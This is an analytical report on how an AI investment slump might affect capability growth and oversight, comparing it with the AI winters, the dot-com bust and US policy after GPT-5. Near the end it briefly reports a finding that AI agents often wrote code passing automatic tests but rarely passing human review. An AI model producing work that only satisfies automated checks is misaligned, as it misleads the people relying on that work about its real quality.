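Chips that companies have already bought would keep working. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the last year's purchases make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If buyers purchased the same amount the next year, the total would grow by 60%, and if purchases fell by 90%, it would still grow by 6%. These growth figures ignore chips that owners retire.

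The leading developers could also take a bigger share of that total. Epoch AI finds that other companies use much of the world's AI computing power. During a slump, some of them would want to get rid of theirs.

Buyers have also ordered far ahead. In August 2026, partners at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that suppliers of key components had full order books until 2028 and sold nearly every GPU before making it (董静, *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*). The firm was launching an AI infrastructure fund at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the shortage. Customers in financial trouble may cancel or renegotiate orders. But large data centres take about two years to build, and owners would probably finish many of those nearing completion.

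Bankruptcy would transfer chips to new owners, not destroy them. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites the telecom networks of the late 1990s, which remained useful after many of their builders had failed. Chips lose value faster than cables, though. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, a new chip will offer 3.3 times the performance per dollar after three years, and the old one will still need electricity and cooling. Cheap second-hand hardware would help for a few years but could not support growth indefinitely.

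Governments might replace some private money. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American developers will seek more defence contracts after a crash. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. The article also predicts that Chinese developers will cope better, because they can draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital. Its claim that language models were reaching a plateau has proved wrong, but its argument about funding doesn't depend on that claim.

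Chinese developers could probably reach the existing frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at computer security, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Going further would be harder, because developers often catch up by training on the output of a stronger model, and they could not keep advancing this way if American companies stopped releasing better ones. China's six leading AI firms also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would need a lot of money from other sources to take the lead.

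Catching up with the best models would meanwhile get cheaper. Andreessen Horowitz's partners put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion. If a model costs $4 billion now, matching it in two years would cost about $440 million if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or $40 million if it falls tenfold a year. A dangerous capability could therefore spread to many more groups even if the best models stopped improving.

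### What would make it worse

In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), the investor David Cahn argues that AI companies are much more vulnerable than the software companies that survived the last downturn in technology investment. The software companies could cut staff until their income covered their costs. Cahn says most AI start-ups have few employees and spend almost all their money on GPUs, so they can't use layoffs to survive until the market recovers. They would have to raise money at a much lower valuation or go bankrupt. Many venture funds have also spent their whole budgets for 2026 and may have little left for rescues.

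Cahn has a good argument about start-ups, but most of them don't train frontier models. If they failed, model developers would lose customers, while the GPUs the start-ups had rented would become available to others. He doesn't expect the technology to stall either. He reports rapid recent progress in chip design and other engineering, and thinks the market fell because investors had put too much into infrastructure.

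The largest companies are less likely to run out of money, but they depend on lenders more than they used to. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank found that most of the big American cloud companies spent more cash in 2026 than their operations brought in. The bank cites forecasts that big American technology companies will invest about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. They would struggle to invest that much if lenders lost confidence.

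Smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, are under more strain. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record in early November.

Local opposition could slow construction even if the money were available. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028. If new capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, losing 30% of it would delay the build-out by less than five months. The effect would be much larger if the pauses lasted for years or if lenders responded by abandoning other projects.

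### Three sizes of slump

A "fall in investment" could mean that spending grows more slowly, stops growing or collapses. The table gives estimates of how much the time horizon would grow over 18 months in each case, starting from METR's seven-month doubling time. The higher figures are based on efficiency continuing to triple every year. The lower figures are based on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that efficiency growth slows along with compute growth. The lower figures show the long-run pace, so they probably understate progress in the first year or two, before the slowdown has taken full effect.

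| Training budget | Yearly growth in training compute | Growth in time horizon over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | 5-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Grows 1.75-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 2.9- to 3.9-fold |
| Stays flat | 1.5-fold | 1.6- to 2.7-fold |
| Falls just enough to freeze compute | None | None to 2.1-fold |

If spending kept growing, but more slowly, capability would still roughly triple over 18 months, even on the pessimistic assumption. This is the easiest case to mistake for a crash, because share prices can collapse when companies grow less than investors had hoped. An official who took falling share prices as a sign that progress had stopped would be badly wrong.

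If spending stayed flat, dangerous capabilities would probably keep growing, because better chips, better methods and new scaffolding for existing models would still raise capability. This growth would be less alarming, however. On the pessimistic assumption, the time horizon would take more than two years to double, which would give governments and defenders much more time.

If investment collapsed, it is doubtful that the best models would keep gaining dangerous capabilities. A developer that had to cut training compute by 90% would need training efficiency to triple every year for about two years before a new model could match the old one's effective compute. Companies might stop attempting frontier models and use their remaining chips to serve paying customers. But people with less money could still improve existing models or train their own equivalents. The danger would then come less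 from new capabilities than from more people having the existing ones.

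## The AI winters: what was cut and what went on improving

Histories of AI usually describe two winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, when funders lost faith in the field. Research on machine translation had already collapsed in the late 1960s. These slumps are a rough test of whether capability keeps rising when money and attention fall, although at least one historian doubts that the first winter happened.

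### Machine translation after 1966

In the 1950s American government agencies began paying researchers to make computers translate Russian scientific papers. By 1964 the agencies wanted to know what they were getting for their money, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts the spending at $19.8 million over about a decade. The Department of Defense had provided 60% of it, the National Science Foundation a third and the CIA the rest.

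The results were poor. In one test on physics papers, readers were 21% slower with raw machine translations than with human ones, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editors could correct the output, but that used up the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 words, while contract translators charged $33. A 1954 demonstration, which used simple or selected sentences, had produced more readable English than machines produced from real papers ten years later. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

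That was a fair judgment of the technology of the day. But the committee also wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. Its chairman suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the average of about $2 million the agencies had been spending on machine translation. The academy had asked him for a figure because it feared that officials who read the report on its own would cut this research too.

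The danger was real because most funded research on language processing was then aimed at full machine translation (Hutchins 1996). Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions had translation projects. The archived Wikipedia article *AI winter* goes further and says that research ended. But Pangeanic, a translation company, points out that some projects continued, including one at Wayne State University.

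### Lighthill and the Pentagon

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess AI as an outsider. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published with replies from Sutherland and three other researchers as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

Lighthill blamed many of AI's failures on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. A program with 30 options at each step must consider 900 sequences after two steps and about 590 trillion after ten. A computer ten times as fast can't search even one step further. Lighthill thought that handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach" and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. He had more respect for programs that contained a lot of knowledge about one subject,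 such as DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

An overview published with the archived report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their main funder. It lasted almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to a new national programme. But the report may have been a result of lost confidence as much as a cause. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, by the American AI pioneer John McCarthy, gives a more neutral reason, that the council wanted help deciding on grant requests.

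The American cuts of the 1970s had a different cause. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly provided more than half of the world's money for AI, and gave most of it to MIT and Stanford. The Vietnam War then made people uneasy about military influence over universities, and in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military use. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants. Haigh doesn't say how much money AI lost in total. The law applied to every kind of research, so it tightened AI funding for reasons unrelated to what AI could do.

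### A winter in which the field grew

Haigh thinks the first AI winter is largely a myth. The loss of easy military money hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many more universities.

His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year during the supposed depths of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books throughout the decade, whereas growth in its use had stalled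 in the mid-1960s, which many histories treat as a golden age.

These figures measure interest in AI, not money or results, and computer science as a whole was booming. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 ten years later. That is growth of about 20% a year, almost the same as SIGART's over the nine years from 1969. AI may therefore have only kept its share of a fast-growing subject. Even so, a field that attracts new members this quickly isn't in general decline. The 1970s therefore suggest that a few funders can lose confidence while everyone else carries on. They are weaker evidence that capability can survive a general slump.

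### The collapse of expert systems

Haigh accepts that the slump of the late 1980s was real. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules taken from interviews with human experts. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used the best-known one, XCON, to turn customers' computer orders into plans for the factory. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold software for building such systems, and two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers favoured. DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because of fears that Japan would overtake the United States in computing.

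At a conference in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that these expectations could end in disaster. He described a worst case in which DARPA's programme failed, the start-ups went under and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". By the end of the decade, much of it had happened. DARPA dropped its self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards fast numerical calculation. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

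Customers lost confidence in expert systems mainly because the commercial returns were poor. The systems were as capable as before, but they cost too much to maintain, because software meant to replace scarce experts required companies to hire new ones. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own systems, and few other companies could afford that. The reasons for DARPA's retreat are less clear-cut, since several of its projects had disappointed on technical grounds and the government was also cutting budgets.

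The slump was not worldwide either. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Chess, logic and grammar

If AI capability had followed confidence in the field, progress should have stalled after 1987. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collects measurements for several kinds of program, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* provide further chess ratings.

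| Measure | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list | 1,631 (1984) | 2,902 (2006) |
| Accuracy at parsing sentences | 60–77% (1989) | 90% (1992), 93.2% (2008) |
| Time to solve one logic problem | 1,805 seconds (1994) | 0.11 seconds (1996), 0.01 seconds (2001) |

Chess is the longest and smoothest series. Elo points measure players' strength: a beginner has about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. Grace finds that chess programs gained around 50 points a year for four decades, with fairly steady progress from the 1960s until about 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* likewise finds no very large jumps on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018.

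A program's expected score against an opponent is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is its Elo lead and a draw counts as half a win. At 50 points a year, programs gained 300 points between 1974 and 1980, so a 1980 program would be expected to score 85% against its 1974 predecessor. Between 1986 and 1999, while conference attendance was falling, the same rate would give a gain of 650 points, and a 1999 program would be expected to score 98% against its 1986 predecessor. The figures for the 1970s are less certain because the early ratings are rough estimates. AI Impacts could not find the source of the usual starting point, a rating of 800 in 1957.

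The logic problem in the table is to determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. It is a textbook case of the combinatorial explosion, since every extra variable doubles the number of combinations. Better methods avoided most of the search on many practical problems, though they didn't remove the explosion. The researcher who compiled these times chose problems that highlighted the progress, and one of them still took more than 3,000 seconds in 2001. In the 2007 to 2011 competitions that Grace examined, the gain was smaller, at 5% to 15% a year.

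Many language tasks require programs to parse sentences, which means working out their grammatical structure. The error rate for parsing more than halved in three years near the start of the slump, then took another 16 years to fall from 10% to about 7%. The tests differed from year to year, so only the large early improvement is clear.

Grace warns that people tend to keep records where progress is fast, so any collection of such records overstates overall progress. Some abilities hardly improved. For example, a researcher she consulted said that programs for extracting facts from text were still only about 60% accurate after at least 20 years of intensive study.

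### Speech and the return of translation

The early gains in parsing came as researchers adopted statistical methods, which IBM had already used for speech. IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s to find new uses for its mainframe computers. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had a computer learn from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, although most AI researchers thought a program would need to know a great deal about language and the world to understand speech.

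Suppose a sound fits "two" and "too" equally well, and the previous word is "these". If "two" follows "these" 50 times as often as "too" does in the training text, the system writes "two". This method requires a lot of text, but no grammar rules or understanding of the sentence. IBM got much of its text from 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases.

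By 1984 IBM's speech recognition system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although each sentence took a mainframe all night to process. By the end of the 1990s, dictation software on ordinary home computers could handle continuous speech. IBM applied its statistical methods to translation in the late 1980s, with results that Haigh calls equally spectacular. Machine translation had become promising again about twenty years after the ALPAC report, using methods that few of its earlier supporters had expected.

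IBM did not describe Jelinek's work as AI. After the crash, companies that used expert systems renamed them "business logic". An official who judged progress by how well projects called AI were doing would have missed both.

### Neural networks

The work that later mattered most was also outside the mainstream. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. An influential book in 1969 showed that networks with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers would overcome this limit, but researchers needed a method for adjusting all the weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published one, back-propagation, which traces the network's error back through the layers and changes each weight to reduce it.

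Bell Labs used the method to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 banks could buy cheque-reading machines that contained it. Lighthill had thought handwriting out of reach 24 years earlier, though ten digits are much easier to read than ordinary handwriting. Neural networks remained a minority interest until 2012, when Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, compared with about 25% for everyone else. Yann LeCun, who had worked on the digit reader, told one of Grace's correspondents that the winning network was his own old method, made fast enough by GPUs. Today's language models are also neural networks trained by back-propagation.

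For most of those 26 years, the method posed little danger. Its potential depended on computers and data that didn't yet exist, so closer monitoring in 1990 would have found only a system that could read postcodes.

### How well the winters compare with a slump today

The slump after 1987 is good evidence that capability can rise while confidence falls. But the funders who gave up were often right about the methods they were paying for. Translation by hand-written rules never achieved what its supporters had promised, and the market for expert systems did not recover. Much of the progress came from approaches those funders had not backed. If a slump began now, people would be losing faith in the same kind of model that had just been improving, so the winters are an imperfect parallel and could mislead in either direction.

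The slump probably slowed progress in capabilities too. Grants for AI became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Nobody can say how much sooner neural networks would have succeeded if more people had been working on them.

The winters provide almost no evidence about danger. The systems that improved played chess, took dictation and read cheques. Military projects came closest to a dangerous capability, and DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle because it didn't work well enough. Governments cut research, but no regulator or testing body was responsible for the risks of AI, so there was no oversight to relax. Progress was also slow enough to give institutions decades to respond. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human.

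Computing power is the other big difference. It kept getting cheaper throughout both winters because businesses, governments and households wanted computers for other purposes. ALPAC observed in 1966 that the computer industry paid for its own development and that money for language processing played a "distinctly minor role" in better hardware. AI researchers could lose their grants and still buy a much faster machine a few years later. Today, many of the most powerful chips and data centres exist mainly to run AI, so a long slump would reduce investment in that hardware.

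Grace's chess figures give an idea of how much that might slow progress. She estimates, from very noisy data, that faster hardware accounted for about half of the gains. Without it, programs would have gained about 325 points between 1986 and 1999 instead of 650, and the newer program's expected score against the older would have been 87% instead of 98%. The slowdown may be greater for language models, because many of their recent efficiency gains work best at large scale, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes.

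## The dot-com bust: what grew after share prices fell

In the late 1990s investors funded networks and companies that existed only because of the internet, much as they now fund data centres built mainly to run AI. In that respect, the collapse of internet shares in 2000 resembles a future AI crash more closely than the AI winters do.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and reached its low of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, according to AP's *Nasdaq reaches for dot-com peak* (2013). It fell 78%, compared with 44% for the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies. The Nasdaq set its next record in April 2015, according to Fortune's *Nasdaq surpasses internet bubble peak to set new record* (2015). In explaining the crash, EBSCO's *NASDAQ Dive Prompts Dot-Com Crash* points to rising interest rates and the many companies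 that made little or no profit, neither of which was a sign that the internet itself had stopped improving.

### The internet during the bust

| Measure (United States) | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,049 (March 2000) | 1,114 (October 2002) | Down 78% |
| Internet backbone traffic, terabytes a month | 10,000–16,000 (December 1999) | 80,000–140,000 (December 2002) | Up 8- to 9-fold |
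| Internet users | 116.5 million (August 2000) | 143 million (September 2001) | Up 23% |
| Online retail sales per quarter | $5.6 billion (early 2000) | $11.9 billion (late 2002) | Up 2.1-fold |

The traffic estimates are from *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), a talk by Odlyzko, a mathematician who had studied data networks at AT&T. The user numbers are from NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, and the sales figures are from the Census Bureau, via FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026).

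The bust probably slowed the internet's spread. InternetNews' *Two-Thirds Hit the Net* describes a Harris Poll that found no visible growth in the number of American adults online between the spring and autumn of 2001. The article attributes the pause to the weak economy and the collapse of internet investment. Growth in online sales fell from 42% in the year to early 2001 to 21% in the next year, then rose to 28% in the year after that. Of these measures, only traffic shows no sign of the crash, and Odlyzko's estimates of it have wide margins of error.

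### The growth that investors had imagined

Investors had expected much faster growth. In September 2000 the chief operating officer of UUNET, a large network company, claimed that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. That would be a 16-fold increase each year and a million-fold increase overall. Odlyzko's figures show that traffic roughly doubled each year from 1997.

UUNET's chief scientist claimed tenfold growth a year, although his own slides showed the company's domestic network growing sevenfold. Odlyzko calculated that, at the tenfold rate, the network would have had about 2,000 miles of ordinary leased line in mid-1994, too little to connect New York to Los Angeles.

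Officials believed the claims too. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999. In a message that Mauch (2010) quotes on a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko traces a similar figure to an April 1998 Commerce Department paper, which cited UUNET.

Telecom companies made a second mistake by applying the imagined growth rate to all their traffic. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Private data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. If those rates held for four years, total demand would grow by a factor of

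0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.

Over the same four years, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity rose 500-fold. If supply matched demand at the start, potential capacity was 125 times demand by the end. Even if demand had then doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to catch up.

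Odlyzko advised people to think of long-distance fibre as free. He estimated that carrying a home broadband user's data across the backbone would cost a provider about $3 a month. Investors were right to stop funding more fibre, but what they had already funded made the internet cheaper to use.

Someone who trusted the traffic measurements in 1998 could have expected both the crash and the continued growth. Odlyzko (2017), in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, calls the slowdown to a "mere doubling" each year an early warning that the bubble would burst. He also admits that he was wrong to expect traffic to keep doubling each year for a decade or more. Growth continued after the crash but slowed substantially during the 2000s, and by 2015 it had fallen to between 20% and 30% a year in industrialised countries.

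A long slump would probably slow AI more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, because AI has less spare capacity than the internet had and its chips lose value faster than cables.

### Worms and security incidents

Online crime and vandalism also grew. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security team at Carnegie Mellon University, collected reports of computer attacks from organisations. Its yearly totals rose more than sixfold between 2000 and 2003. CERT/CC (2017), a reissue of the centre's annual report for 2003, confirms that year's total.

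| Year | Incidents | Notable worms |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 21,756 | |
| 2001 | 52,658 | Code Red, Nimda |
| 2002 | 82,094 | |
| 2003 | 137,529 | Slammer, Blaster |

*Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), testimony to Congress from the government's auditors, describes the damage done by worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another across a network. Code Red shut down websites and slowed internet service in 2001. In January 2003 Slammer reportedly disabled an emergency call centre, made cash machines fail and caused airlines to cancel flights. It also got into a nuclear power plant's network and disrupted two important systems.

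The totals are a poor measure of how much the danger grew. According to a footnote in CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics*, one incident may involve a single site or thousands, and may last more than a year. A worm that spread to thousands of sites could therefore add no more to the count than a break-in at one office. Surveys by national response teams can overcount instead, because a virus that hits 1,000 institutions is counted 1,000 times if they all report it, as Madnick, Li and Choucri (2009) point out in *Experiences and Challenges with Using CERT Data to Analyze International Cyber Security*.

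Reporting habits also affect the count. In Datamation's *Steep Rise in Net Viruses, Software Security Flaws*, a member of the centre's staff attributes the rise in 2001 to greater awareness of what counts as an incident. The centre's director thought that as many as 80% of incidents went unreported. If organisations had reported 5% of incidents in 2000 and 20% in 2003, the reported total would have quadrupled even if the number of incidents had stayed the same.

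Even a perfect count of incidents would need to be compared with some measure of internet activity. Reported incidents rose 3.8-fold between 2000 and 2002, while backbone traffic roughly quadrupled, so incidents per terabyte stayed about the same. But online sales grew only 1.6-fold, so incidents per dollar spent online more than doubled. The centre stopped publishing the totals in 2004 and set out to develop more meaningful measures.

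The speed of the worms is better evidence that attackers had become more capable. In *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, the centre's director told Congress that days passed between the discovery of Code Red and widespread damage. Nimda caused serious damage within an hour of the first report, and Slammer had a significant impact within minutes. According to Dacey, Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable systems in ten minutes. Speed is not the same as severity, though, since the slower Morris worm of 1988 halted about 10% of the computers then on the internet.

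Attackers did not depend on the stock market. Skilled hackers posted their tools online for anyone to download, and Dacey cites an estimate of 30 to 40 new tools a month. But the growing danger was visible. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before the Slammer worm exploited it, and many users, including parts of Microsoft, had not installed the fix.

### The privacy law that the FTC stopped asking for

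Privacy is a better place to look for a lapse in oversight. On 22 May 2000, ten weeks after the Nasdaq began to fall, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, asked Congress to regulate online privacy. FTC (2000) reported that only 20% of the busiest commercial websites followed all four of its basic principles: telling visitors what data the site collected, letting them choose how it was used, letting them see their own data and keeping it secure. The commission concluded that self-regulation was not enough.

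A new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request on 4 October 2001. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris, 2001), he argued that a workable law would be very hard to write. A recent law had led financial companies to send customers "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also questioned why online businesses should face stricter rules than others, and thought the FTC could do a great deal with existing laws.

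The slump was part of Muris's case. He suggested that a law limited to the internet had perhaps seemed attractive when online commerce was "expanding almost limitlessly". Now that growth was slowing, he thought the government needed to know more about what regulation would cost.

He was right about the slowdown, but it was brief. In the quarter that ended four days before his speech, online sales were only 11% higher than a year earlier. A year later the growth rate was 38%.

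Muris still promised to increase the FTC's resources for privacy by 50%, proposed a national do-not-call list for telemarketers, and planned to check more systematically whether companies followed their own privacy policies. Anthony (2001), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commission's Privacy Agenda*, supported these plans but disagreed with him about legislation, because she thought the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself.

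### The attacks, the election or the crash

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, three weeks before the speech, are another possible explanation. But Muris said national security was outside the FTC's remit and that his staff had been working on the agenda for four months. The attacks may have mattered more in Congress, which could have passed a privacy law without the FTC's encouragement but had urgent new priorities.

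The change of administration is a stronger explanation. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), the report that asked for legislation, passed by three votes to two. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called it "embarrassingly flawed" and opposed letting the government prescribe privacy standards. That was in May 2000, when few people knew how long the slump would last. Muris became chairman in June 2001, according to CBS News (2001), after George W. Bush took office. With two of the five commissioners already opposed, a new chairman was enough to reverse the majority.

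The FTC might well have dropped its request even if share prices had kept rising. In its press release (FTC 2001), the agency attributed the decision to the difficulty of writing a good law and did not mention the internet's slower growth. The crash seems to have given Muris an extra argument for a position he would probably have taken anyway.

### Google and the data left over

In an article in New Labor Forum, Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emeritus at Harvard, argues that the crash also gave companies a reason to exploit personal data. At first, she writes, Google used its records of people's searches and clicks only to improve its search engine. It had many users but no way to make much money from them, and when the bust came, its investors became impatient.

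In Zuboff's account, Google then began using the records to predict which advertisements each person would click, and gathered more data than it needed to run a search engine. Zuboff (2018) calls this excess "behavioral surplus". Zuboff (2022) blames the industry that followed for the "wholesale destruction of privacy" and for new ways of influencing people's behaviour.

If she is right, a slump can increase risk as well as distract regulators, because a company short of revenue may do things it would have avoided while investors were patient. An AI developer in the same position might release a model sooner or spend less on safeguards.

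In *Big Tech Is Watching and Being Watched*, Janeway (2019) considers Zuboff's framework highly abstract but credits her with ample evidence about Google and Facebook. Zuboff's account may also overstate how decisive the crash was. Google would have needed income eventually even without the crash, and advertising was an obvious source. Websites were already collecting plenty of personal data before the bust, which is why the FTC surveyed them in 2000.

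The law the FTC wanted might not have stopped Google. Swindle describes the proposal as covering consumer websites that collected personal identifying information, so it might not have covered a record of searches tied to a browser rather than a name. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and California passed a privacy law in 2018, but Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, thinks the big data companies carried on much as before.

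### The laws that Congress did pass

Congress was willing to regulate during the slump. In July 2002 it passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, after investigators uncovered huge accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and at WorldCom, which owned UUNET. President Bush signed it, so his administration would accept strict new rules when enough investors were angry. The Act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a board to inspect auditors. It did not restrict what internet companies could do with personal data or require them to make their products secure.

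Congress also tightened the computer security rules for federal agencies. A law of October 2000 required them to set up and evaluate security programmes, and a second law in 2002 strengthened these requirements and made them permanent (GAO, 2003). But neither law made software companies responsible for the flaws that the worms exploited.

The crash strengthened oversight where it had exposed wrongdoing, because shareholders had lost money, knew whom to blame and wanted honest accounts. Computer security stayed on the agenda because worms did obvious damage whether the Nasdaq rose or fell. The failed proposal was for a new law against a harm that most people had not yet noticed, and part of the case for it had been the internet's rapid growth.

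Laws against catastrophic misuse of AI are in a similar position, since they also depend on forecasts of what the technology will do. After an AI crash, Congress could pass strict rules on how companies account for data centres while a bill to test models for hacking ability stalled. The FTC's reversal only weakly supports that prediction, because much of it is explained by the change of chairman.

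## Whether governments relax when AI disappoints: August 2025 to June 2026

The FTC changed course after a change of president, so it is hard to tell how much the slump mattered. The ten months after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 are a clearer test, because the Trump administration was in office throughout. Many people concluded in August that AI progress was slowing, and senior officials said much the same in public. By June 2026, the administration was inviting developers to give it early access to their strongest models.

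### Attention that fades before the problem does

In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem can rise and fade even if the problem itself stays the same. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. The problem exists, but few people notice it.
2. People discover it with alarm and feel enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realise how much real progress would cost.
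4. Their interest gradually declines.
5. Attention moves elsewhere, although the problem still gets more of it than before stage two.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it using 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas the paper singles out, including defence and welfare, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood argue that the timing of stage three matters a great deal. If people realise the costs only after the government has acted, early enthusiasm has already produced agencies with staff and budgets, which don't close by themselves when interest fades.

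These data are grouped by decade, so they can't show whether a government neglected something for ten months. They also count reorganisations without recording whether an agency became stricter or more lenient. But the distinction between abolishing and replacing an organisation is useful here. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name and accompanying speeches suggested less concern about safety, but the government still had a body that could test models.

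Downs described people who grow tired of a problem they still consider serious. After GPT-5, some officials instead decided that the problem had never been as serious as they had heard. Their relaxation may be harder to reverse, because they would need new evidence and not just a reminder.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Much of the disappointment was with the product. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, attributes this to a broken router, tight usage limits and unpopular changes to the model's personality. The router chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question, so when it failed, a customer could get a poor answer from a weak version even though a much better one was available. OpenAI soon let customers choose a model again and restored the older GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally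 screwed up some things".

The name made matters worse because, until then, a new number in the GPT series had meant a bigger and clearly more capable model, trained with much more computing power. GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors. OpenAI had also released the reasoning models o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so customers had already seen much of the improvement. Transformer suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving o3 the name GPT-5.

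METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, compared with roughly an hour and a half for o3, released less than four months earlier. At that pace, the horizon would double about every six and a half months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that recent progress might have been even faster than the long-term trend.

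METR next measured an OpenAI model in November 2025, when it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes and called this on trend. Compared with GPT-5's estimate alone, this implies a doubling time of about 14 months, but the newer model's margin of error, from 75 to 350 minutes, is too wide to show whether progress had slowed. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, five times GPT-5's horizon.

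Some of the disappointment was justified. GPT-5 was evidence against forecasts of sudden acceleration. Its time horizon at an 80% success rate was only about 25 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the best earlier models. METR had also found that AI agents often wrote code that passed automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

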